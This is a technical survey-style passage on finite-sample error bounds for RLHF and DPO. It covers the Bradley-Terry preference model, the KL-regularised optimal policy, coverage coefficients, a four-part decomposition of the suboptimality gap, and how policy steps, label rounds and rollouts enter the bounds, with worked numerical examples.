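# Error bounds for online reinforcement learning from human feedback and the number of updates they require

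## Learning from human preferences, and what an error bound says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most often language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Theorists have proved upper limits, called error bounds, on how far the trained system can fall short of the best possible one. Some online methods, which keep generating new outputs during training, have smaller bounds than offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learn from a fixed set of comparisons. The smaller bounds hold only after enough online updates, and the number required depends on the method and on what counts as an update.

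Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and good ones are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because the formula penalised them for continuing. Comparing two outputs is much easier for a person than writing a formula or demonstrating ideal behaviour. The survey traces learning from such comparisons to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later.

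### Prompts, responses and labels

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the text the model returns. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to every prompt, so a language model is a policy. Preference training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model already trained on example answers. Each of the n preference labels records which of two sampled responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better.

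Nearly all the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model of how annotators choose. Each response has a true reward r*(x,y), which nobody observes, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses differ in reward by 1, the better one has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 2 raises that to 88%, and with equal rewards each response has a 50% chance. So even if the model holds exactly, about 27 labels in 100 will favour the worse response when the difference is 1. With 100 labels on that pair, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.23, and halving that error takes 400 labels.

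This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the constant can't be learned from any number of labels. It isn't needed to find the best policy, because it doesn't affect which policy is best.

This assumption is strong. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. The basic Bradley-Terry model allows for the noise but uses the same r* for every annotator.

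### The objective and the policy that maximises it

The aim of training is a policy with high reward that stays near the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first average is over prompts and responses from π. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The KL strength β sets how heavily J penalises this divergence. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) write η for this weight in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They explain that reward alone is a poor target because a policy that only maximises a "safety reward" tends to refuse every request. The suboptimality gap of a trained policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the policy with the highest J.

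That best policy has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Fix one prompt and a reward r, and gather both terms of the objective under a single average over responses from π:

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it to get

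π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective for this prompt is then β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximises the objective. The gap between any other policy's objective and the maximum is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref, with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy picks the better response 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

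### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

Knowing the formula for π* does not produce the policy, because r* is unknown and Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. The standard route has two stages. The first fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the r̂ that makes the observed labels most probable. This means minimising

−Σ log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))

over the labelled pairs, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the other one. The second stage puts r̂ in place of r* in the objective and maximises it by reinforcement learning. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards those that scored well. This stage needs a steady supply of new responses but no new labels.

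DPO does away with the separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the closed form gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

so every reward can be written in terms of its own best policy. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, and in a difference the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

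The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. At the start, π equals π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero and each pair contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. Training is supervised learning on a fixed dataset. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently misranks.

Although the substitution is exact, the two routes are guaranteed to end at the same policy only if the available reward models and policies correspond one to one, both fits reach their minimum, and the reinforcement learning stage finds the maximiser for r̂. Stopping that stage early adds to the error from having finitely many labels.

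Researchers usually secure the correspondence by assuming realisability, meaning that the true reward r*, or the best policy π*, lies in the class the learner searches. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-stage method and DPO with and without this assumption, given infinite data and perfect optimisation. If both r* and π* are realisable, both methods reach π*. If only r* is realisable, the two-stage method still finds the best policy available, while DPO can miss it. If only π* is realisable, DPO finds it, while the two-stage method can fail because it maximises the wrong reward. This failure of the two-stage method is a practical concern when the reward model is much smaller than the policy.

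*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of the first kind that is small enough to check by hand. Three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and it gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The data is infinite, but nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO therefore raises θ until the reward difference it implies between those two is close to the true difference of 1, which happens at θ ≈ 0.1 when β = 10. This makes the second response, the best one, less likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. More labels in the same proportions would not help DPO. The two-stage route recovers all three rewards from the same data and moves θ to about −0.05, which raises the average to about 2.02.

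### Coverage

The lopsided comparisons in that example point to something every bound in this field has to deal with, namely which responses the data contain. Coverage is how well the data represent the responses a given policy would produce. A common measure is the largest value, over all responses, of

(probability under the policy) / (probability under the distribution that produced the data).

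Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and the data come from π_ref, which produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If B's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.28, the closed form gives a best policy that produces B about 80% of the time. The ratio of the best policy's probability to π_ref's is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for A and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for B, so the coverage coefficient is 8. It is high because the best policy usually produces B, which makes up only a tenth of the data. A policy identical to π_ref would have a coefficient of 1, the minimum, and if B never appeared in the data the coefficient would be infinite. Bounds differ in whether they need good coverage for every policy or only for policies near the reference.

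### How to read a finite-sample bound

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that shows all the usual parts. A learner must choose one of A options using a fixed dataset of N noisy reward measurements (actual scores, in this case, and not comparisons). It averages the measurements for each option, subtracts a penalty that is larger for options with few measurements, and picks the highest result. If N is at least 8C* log(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the best option and the chosen one is at most

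4 √(C* log(4A/δ) / N).

C* is the coverage coefficient of the best option. The probability is over the random draw of the dataset, so δ = 0.05 means that at most one dataset in twenty would be unrepresentative enough to break the guarantee. With ten options, a best option that accounts for half the data (C* = 2), δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, the bound is about 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Reducing δ tenfold to 0.005 raises the bound by only 16%, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Halving the bound requires four times as much data.

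Solving the formula for the amount of data gives the sample complexity, which is how much data guarantees a gap no larger than ε. Here, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 21,400 measurements. Theorists would usually write the sample complexity as Õ(C*/ε²). The O means "at most a constant times", so the 16 is omitted, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors such as log(4A/δ) are omitted too.

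This shorthand is fine for seeing how a bound grows but risky for comparing two methods at a particular n. A bound of 100/n has a better rate than one of 1/√n, yet it is larger until n reaches 10,000. Some of the omitted factors are enormous. One theorem for online RLHF in the same monograph contains exp(2r_max + r_max/β), where r_max limits the size of the rewards. Quoting only the theorem's square-root rate leaves out this factor, which is about 163,000 at r_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

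Results for methods that collect new labels in rounds often bound the regret, which is the sum of the suboptimality gaps of the policies used in rounds 1 to K. Dividing by K gives the average gap. Regret of 10√K means an average gap of 10/√K, which is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000. The average is also the expected gap of a policy picked at random from the K. It does not bound the gap of the last policy, which is the one a developer would normally keep. To get a bound that holds with high probability for the randomly picked policy, the simple conversion that Chen and colleagues give divides by δ, the allowed probability of failure, so the bound at 90% confidence is ten times larger.

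All of these are upper bounds, so a method's actual gap can be smaller than its bound. If the best known bound is 0.1 for an online method and 0.3 for DPO, DPO's actual gap could still be 0.05, and the difference between the bounds might come entirely from the proofs. Showing that the online method is better requires a lower bound for DPO, which here means a proof that its gap is more than 0.1 on some problem.

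An argument of this sort justifies the penalty in the option-picking rule. Chen and colleagues consider two options with true rewards 1 and 0, and a dataset with one measurement of the worse option and N − 1 of the better. A learner that skips the penalty and picks the highest raw average has an expected gap of at least 0.075 however large N becomes, because the single measurement of the worse option is sometimes far too high. With the penalty, the learner picks the better option with high probability once N is large.

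Shi and colleagues prove that reward learning can estimate rewards more accurately than DPO from the same amount of preference data. In their task, each response is two tokens long, and the part of the reward still to be learned depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this sparsity to keep its squared error on reward differences to at most order k log d / n. DPO's implicit reward for the first token also depends on the reference policy's likely next token, so it is no longer sparse, and no estimator of that form can achieve an error below order d/n once n is around d² or more. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, DPO's lower bound is about 14 times the reward model's upper bound.

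The separation is real but narrow. The fast rate holds for an estimator that directly restricts the number of nonzero coefficients. The proved rate for the computationally efficient alternative is √(k log d / n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the lower bound applies. In terms of the suboptimality gap, the two bounds are separated only between roughly 1 million and 14 million labels for the same d and k. The result does not include the number of online updates, because the proof assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact maximiser of the learned reward.

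## Two kinds of online update and where each enters the error

A real training run stops before it reaches the exact maximiser, so its error bound has to include the number of updates. But papers use "update", "iteration" and "step" for several different events.

### Policy steps, label rounds and rollouts

The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model to solve mathematics problems, separates these events into nested loops. The outer loop runs I times, and each pass retrains the reward model on the policy's recent outputs. Within each pass, the algorithm draws M batches of questions, samples G responses to each question from the current policy, and adjusts the policy's parameters μ times on each batch. With I = 3, M = 500, μ = 2, G = 64 and 16 questions per batch, the run retrains the reward model 3 times, adjusts the policy 3,000 times and generates about 1.5 million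 responses. A researcher could fairly describe this run as 3 iterations, 1,500 steps or 3,000 updates.

A policy step, counted by t, is one update to the policy's parameters. A rollout is a response that the current policy generates during training. A label round, counted by K, is one cycle of sampling from the current policy, collecting new preference labels and retraining. If the initial dataset came from π_ref, it counts as the first round, so offline DPO on such data has K = 1.

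Notation varies between papers, so the letter alone doesn't show which count is meant. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use t for gradient steps. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses t for label rounds, each with m labels and one policy update. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, use t for reward-model updates and k for the policy updates inside each, almost the reverse of the usage in this report. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), one "iteration" includes a new preference dataset, a newly trained reward model and an entire run of policy optimisation.

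### Cases that are hard to classify

PPO with a frozen reward model generates new responses throughout training but collects no new labels, so t may be in the thousands while K stays at 1. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call this online RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*, although the preference data never change. Real projects often fall in between. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes labelling and policy training as steps that developers can repeat continuously, but most of its comparisons came from the supervised models that preceded PPO. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers kept changing their data collection and training as labels accumulated, so K has no clear value.

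Iterative DPO collects new labels but uses no reinforcement learning. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each round samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains labels for them and minimises the DPO loss on that batch. The gradient steps within a round are ordinary supervised learning on fixed data. Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that such methods are only partially online.

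The source of the labels also matters. The training recipe in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) takes its new labels from a proxy model trained on public preference datasets. Further rounds can move the policy toward responses the proxy scores highly, but they add no human judgements beyond those used to train the proxy. Xiong and colleagues consider a proxy a second choice to online human feedback because it is less reliable once the policy has moved far from the original data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also uses a model to label responses, but that model defines the true reward r* for the experiment, so its labels are informative about r* by construction.

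When training takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, only the first step uses responses from the current policy. With μ = 4, the policy that generated the batch is 0, 1, 2 and then 3 steps out of date, yet all four steps count towards t. *DeepSeekMath*'s algorithm compensates by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, within limits, though the reported training run avoided the issue by setting μ = 1. Responses also become stale in large systems because these generate responses and train the policy at the same time. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), a single small batch can mix responses from several versions of the policy. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older responses slowed the early training of an 8-billion-parameter model. A step count proved for fresh responses may therefore be too low for a pipeline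 that uses stale ones.

### Splitting the gap into four parts

Let J be the true objective and Ĵ the same objective with the learned reward r̂ in place of r*. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises Ĵ, and π_t the policy after t steps. Start from the suboptimality gap J(π*) − J(π_t), then subtract and add back Ĵ(π*), Ĵ(π̂) and Ĵ(π_t):

J(π*) − J(π_t) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_t)] + [Ĵ(π_t) − J(π_t)].

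Each bracket simplifies.

- J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) compares two objectives at the same policy, so the KL penalties cancel. What remains is the average of r* − r̂ over responses from π*, the reward error on the best policy.
- Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. It equals −β KL(π* ‖ π̂).
- Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_t) is the optimisation error. It equals β KL(π_t ‖ π̂), and is zero only when training has reached the maximiser.
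- Ĵ(π_t) − J(π_t) is the average of r̂ − r* over responses from π_t, the reward error on the current policy.

The two KL formulas come from the closed-form calculation in the previous section, which works for any reward. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states the result as a lemma. The formulas require that π̂ maximise Ĵ over all policies. If the learner searches a smaller class, they can fail, but Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is still at most zero if π* is in the class.

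Dropping the bracket that is never positive gives an upper bound:

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (reward error on π*) + (reward error on π_t) + β KL(π_t ‖ π̂).

Song and colleagues prove the special case π_t = π̂, where the last term vanishes.

The two reward errors have no meaning separately. Add a constant c(x) to the learned reward of every response to prompt x. The reward error on π* falls by the average of c(x), the reward error on π_t rises by the same amount, and π̂ does not change. Their sum is the average of

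[r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)] − [r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)],

with y₁ drawn from π* and y₂ from π_t. So only errors in reward differences matter, and differences are what Bradley-Terry labels reveal. The standard guarantee for maximum likelihood, which Song and colleagues use, limits the average squared error in these differences to order 1/n on pairs like those in the data.

### What each kind of update can change

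Return to the prompt with two responses, where π_ref produces B 10% of the time, B's true reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.28. Suppose the reward model overrates B and puts the difference at 1.5. The best policy still produces B about 80% of the time, but the maximiser of the learned objective produces it 96% of the time. If both reward functions give A a score of zero, the reward error on π* is −0.40 and the bracket that is never positive is −0.05. Neither changes during policy training. The other two do:

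| Probability of B under π_t | Optimisation error | Reward error on π_t | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (π_ref) | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 96% (π̂) | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

Policy steps target only the optimisation error. They leave r̂ unchanged, but they change which responses the policy produces and therefore which of the reward model's errors affect the policy. Here the policy shifts towards the response that r̂ scores too highly, so the reward error on π_t rises at every stage. The last stretch of training removes 0.05 of optimisation error but adds 0.08 of reward error, which leaves the policy slightly worse.

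A label round changes r̂, which changes π̂ and all four brackets. If new labels brought the learned difference down to 1, both reward errors would disappear. The policy that produces B 96% of the time would still have a gap of 0.03, but all of it would now be optimisation error, which further policy steps could remove. New labels can therefore raise the optimisation error while reducing the total error still to come. They help only if they are informative about the reward differences that matter, and labels from a proxy cannot correct the proxy's own mistakes.

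*DeepSeekMath*'s outer loop also replaces the reference policy with the current one. This changes the KL penalty, and therefore J and π*. The decomposition holds within each pass, but gaps from different passes are relative to different optimal policies.

Rollouts have no separate term in the error decomposition. Drawing more of them per step gives a more accurate estimate of the direction in which to move the policy, which affects how quickly the optimisation error falls. J averages over all prompts, while training uses a finite sample. A policy whose parameters are shared across prompts can therefore fit its training prompts well and still do worse on new ones, so a full analysis of a real run would need an extra term for this gap. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the errors from finite prompts and finite rollouts per prompt separately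 from the error due to a mismatched reward.

### The condition for overtaking an offline method

Call the sum of the two reward errors the online method's statistical error, assuming realisability, so that it comes only from having finitely many labels. The online policy is sure to be better than the offline one once

online statistical error + remaining optimisation error < offline method's suboptimality gap.

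Suppose DPO's gap is 0.30 and the online statistical error is at most 0.10. The online method outperforms DPO once its optimisation error falls below 0.20. If the statistical error were 0.28, the optimisation error would have to fall below 0.02, which takes more policy steps. If the statistical error were 0.30 or more, this condition could not guarantee an advantage after any number of policy steps, and the online method would need more or better labels. Moving from π_ref to π̂ can improve Ĵ by at most the range of the learned reward, so the initial optimisation error is no larger than that range.

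In practice theorists have bounds and not the gaps themselves, so a proof needs an upper bound on the left that is smaller than a lower bound on the right. The statistical bound also has to cover the policy that training actually stops at. Song and colleagues prove theirs for π̂, using the fact that its KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β when learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. A short argument extends this to an unfinished run. If π_t scores at least as well as π_ref on the learned objective, then

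β KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) ≤ (average r̂ under π_t) − (average r̂ under π_ref) ≤ 2R′.

The same limit therefore applies to π_t, and so does the bound on the reward errors. The remaining optimisation error can then be added on.

DPO also has to be trained, and stopping it early adds error. If r̂ is DPO's implicit reward, this error appears in the decomposition's reward errors rather than its optimisation error, because the current policy always exactly maximises its own Ĵ. Nika and colleagues include a term for the error from unfinished training and prove that, in their setting, it falls exponentially with the number of gradient steps. A fair comparison gives both methods a finite training budget.

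### Theorems without a step count

Many theorems define the trained policy as the exact maximiser of the learned objective. That sets π_t = π̂ and makes the optimisation error zero, so the result does not depend on t. Song and colleagues do this for RLHF. Kim and colleagues' algorithm similarly finds the exact minimiser of the DPO loss in each label round. Their result depends on K, but ten rounds could mean ten gradient steps or ten million. Leaving out t is reasonable when the question is how many labels a method needs, but a developer cannot use the result to decide when to stop training or to check whether the better bound applies yet to a particular run.

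Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, object that treating policy optimisation as exact misses the benefits of the reinforcement learning process. Their bound has an explicit term for the number of gradient steps. However, they assume that the true rewards are available, so n is the number of prompts and the bound does not include reward error from a finite number of labels.

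Nika and colleagues account for both sources of error. They first assume an oracle that solves every optimisation problem exactly, then replace it with gradient methods and add terms that shrink as t grows. For RLHF, the same t counts the steps that fit the reward model and the steps that train the policy. But if the reward model's training stops early, further policy training on the resulting r̂ cannot remove the errors in it.

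## Why online reward maximisation can have a better bound than offline training

Policy steps do not change the reward model, so the best bound they can reach depends on how accurate that model is and which responses it scores incorrectly. An online method and DPO can start from the same preference labels and still differ in how much those errors affect them.

### The error of a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood

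Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. In a language model the features would be the activations just before the last layer, so fitting the reward model would mean learning only that layer's weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences, over the labelled pairs, is at most

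(C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a universal constant. With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000 the square root is about 0.1. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. It is about 5 if they lie between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between −5 and 5. When one response is far better than the other, annotators nearly always choose it, and their labels reveal little about how much better it is.

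This error is an average over the labelled pairs, while the suboptimality gap depends on responses from π* and π̂. Let v be the average features under π* minus the average features under π̂. Let Σ be the average, over labelled pairs, of the feature difference multiplied by its own transpose. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

(reward error on π*) + (reward error on π̂) ≤ (root-mean-square error on labelled pairs) × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

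The last factor is a coverage term. Suppose the responses in each labelled pair differ in exactly one feature, by 1, and π* and π̂ also differ by 1 in a single feature. If only 1% of the labelled pairs differ in that feature, the coverage term is 10, which raises the bound as much as losing 99% of the labels would.

Plain maximum likelihood has a further problem, because v depends on π̂, and maximising r̂ favours responses that r̂ overrates. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximises r̂, with no KL penalty, has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their pessimistic method rates each policy by the lowest average reward consistent with the labels, which gives a bound of √(d/n) times the coverage of π* alone. They also prove that no method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. That limit applies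 to any method trained on those n labels, including PPO with a frozen reward model.

For nonlinear rewards, their bound includes a constant that doesn't shrink as labels are added. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this constant. The error then falls to zero as n grows, provided the range of allowed parameters is small enough and the labelled pairs carry information about every parameter. The second condition means that the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like Σ, built from the reward model's gradients, must be positive. That requires at least as many pairs as parameters, so the result can't cover a reward model with billions of trainable weights. This condition can help in choosing which labels to collect. In a simulated running task with an 84-parameter reward model, adding 50 trajectories chosen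 to raise this eigenvalue increased accuracy from 73% to 96%, while adding 50 random ones increased it to only 77%.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues do without features and measure coverage by ratios of probabilities. Global coverage holds with constant C_glo if

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy π, every prompt and every response. Some policy always answers x with y, so the condition amounts to π_ref(y|x) ≥ 1/C_glo for every y. C_glo is therefore at least as large as the number of possible responses. For summaries of exactly 53 tokens, the maximum length in Song and colleagues' experiments, and a vocabulary of 50,000, that number is about 10²⁴⁹.

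Local KL-ball coverage requires the same inequality only for policies whose average KL divergence from π_ref is at most a chosen radius. Its constant, C_loc, depends on the radius and is never larger than C_glo.

### A policy that fits the data and still fails

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses, the third of which π_ref never produces, to show that DPO needs global coverage. The numbers here are for β = 1.

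| Response | π_ref | True reward | π* | A policy DPO can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 1 | 73% | 66% |
| y₂ | 50% | 0 | 27% | 24% |
| y₃ | 0% | any | 0% | 10% |

The last column multiplies the best policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂ by e^(−0.1) and assigns the remaining probability to y₃. This makes both implicit rewards too low by 0.1 but leaves the difference between them correct. The DPO loss depends only on that difference, so it is the same for this policy as for π*, and no number of labels on y₁ and y₂ can distinguish the two. Yet this policy sometimes produces y₃, which π_ref never does, so the KL penalty is infinite and J is −∞. Song and colleagues require each implicit reward to be accurate, as well as the difference between them. Their example still works for any nonzero error, because any positive probability on y₃ makes the KL penalty infinite.

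A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so suppose instead that π_ref produces y₃ with probability 10⁻¹⁵ and that y₃ has a true reward of 0. A dataset of a million pairs would almost certainly not contain y₃. The policy in the last column then has a suboptimality gap of about 3.0, compared with 0.12 for the untrained reference policy.

The example proves that bad solutions exist, but whether DPO training reaches one depends on how the policy generalises. Song and colleagues trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among half of 500 responses, with a separate parameter for each response. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained nothing about their quality. In a second simulation, 16 features described 100 responses, and the comparisons covered only 50 of those responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the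 best response, which was not in the data. Shared features can therefore provide coverage that probability ratios do not measure.

### Why the RLHF policy stays near the reference

The RLHF policy π̂ has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2R′/β because it scores at least as well as π_ref on the learned objective. Its KL penalty, which is β times this divergence, therefore can't exceed the learned reward it gains over π_ref. That gain is at most 2R′ when learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′.

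In the three-response example, the closed form gives y₃ zero probability whenever π_ref does. If π_ref gives it 10⁻¹⁵ and R′ = 1, π̂ gives it at most e² times as much. A reward model with a mean-square error of 0.01, the same as that of the DPO policy's implicit reward, then leaves a gap of at most about 0.004, whereas DPO's gap can be 3.0. The methods' actual gaps can therefore differ on this problem, as well as their bounds.

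### Comparing the two guarantees

Song and colleagues prove both guarantees from the bound derived earlier, the average error in reward differences between responses from π* and from the trained policy. That average is no larger than the root-mean-square error on the same pairs. If neither policy's probabilities exceed those of π_ref by more than a factor C, the mean-square error on these pairs is at most C² times its value on pairs from π_ref. Writing ε for the mean-square reward error on responses from π_ref,

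DPO: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O(C_glo √ε)

RLHF: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O(C_loc √ε), with C_loc taken at radius 2R′/β.

Since ε falls in proportion to 1/n, a constant ten times larger costs a hundred times as many labels.

The comparison assumes bounded rewards for RLHF only. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could score y₃ so highly that RLHF fails too. They argue that developers routinely clip or normalise reward-model scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no natural limit. Clipping it inside the DPO loss would affect only responses in the dataset, which doesn't include y₃. This defence is reasonable, but it means that much of RLHF's advantage comes from being able to limit the score of every response, including unlabelled ones.

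The local constant can also be enormous. If π_ref gives y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a policy that produces y₃ 5% of the time and otherwise matches π* has a KL divergence from π_ref of only about 1.6, which is within the limit of 2R′/β = 2. C_loc is therefore at least 5 × 10¹³, and the RLHF guarantee is useless here even though the actual gap is tiny. Song and colleagues note that, in general, a policy can have a small KL divergence and still have an exponentially large probability ratio. The closed form gives a better constant for the exact maximiser, whose ratio to π_ref never exceeds exp(2R′/β). This bound is 7.4 in the example, but about 485 million at β = 0.1.

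A bound for a run that stops early cannot use that better constant. A policy that gives y₃ a probability of 0.3% and otherwise matches π* has a higher J than π_ref, but its ratio on y₃ is 3 × 10¹². The bound therefore needs the constant for the whole KL ball, unless it controls the ratios some other way.

### Adding unlabelled responses to DPO

If DPO's weakness is that it doesn't control the KL divergence, penalising that divergence on fresh responses should help. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) does this. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs and uses responses sampled from the current policy to estimate and penalise the divergence from π_ref. The new responses need neither labels nor reward scores, so K stays at 1. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee with the local constant for a version that strictly enforces the limit 2R′/β.

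The experiments compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using two sizes of the Pythia language model. GPT-4 was the judge, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

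The reductions in KL divergence are far larger than the variation between runs. The win-rate gain is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation is about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for chat, DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

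HyPO's win rate on TL;DR is still below PPO's, so controlling the KL divergence accounts for only part of PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

### Offline methods that need less coverage

Pessimistic offline methods have better guarantees than DPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which changes one line of DPO. DPO's implicit reward is β log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and χPO's is β(z + log z). The extra z corresponds to a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy favours responses that are rare under π_ref.

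When true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy's ratio to π_ref is at most of order 1 + R/β under the combined penalty, but can reach exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these values are 11 and about 22,000. The combined penalty also makes the bad solution in the three-response example much easier to exclude. When π_ref gives y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the DPO policy's implicit reward for y₃ is about 32. Under χPO's formula it would be nearly 10¹⁴, so even a loose limit on implicit rewards excludes the policy.

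Huang and colleagues assume such a limit, V, on differences in implicit reward. For any comparison policy π, and with β tuned to it, they prove that χPO's average reward falls short of π's by at most order

V e^(2R) √(C_π log(|Π|/δ) / n).

|Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_π is the average of π/π_ref over responses from π. For the earlier prompt, where π_ref produces B 10% of the time and the best policy produces it 80% of the time, C_π is about 6.4. Only the comparison policy's coverage matters, so χPO can compete with any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve this. If they are right, an offline method can have a weaker coverage requirement than online reward maximisation.

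The two guarantees are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues measure reward without subtracting a KL penalty. Their limit V must also hold for responses outside the dataset, which clipping during training does not ensure. The best β depends on C_π, which a developer doesn't know, and the default β gives a bound with C_π in place of the smaller √C_π. Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences don't follow a model such as Bradley-Terry, data that covers a single good policy is no longer enough. Adding a supervised loss to DPO is a simpler form of pessimism, but it has the guarantee only if the policy class is convex, which is not true of language models.

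Pessimism also doesn't add information that the offline data lacks. If good responses are rare under π_ref, C_π is large. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learner restricted to responses from the initial policy.

### When the model classes are too small

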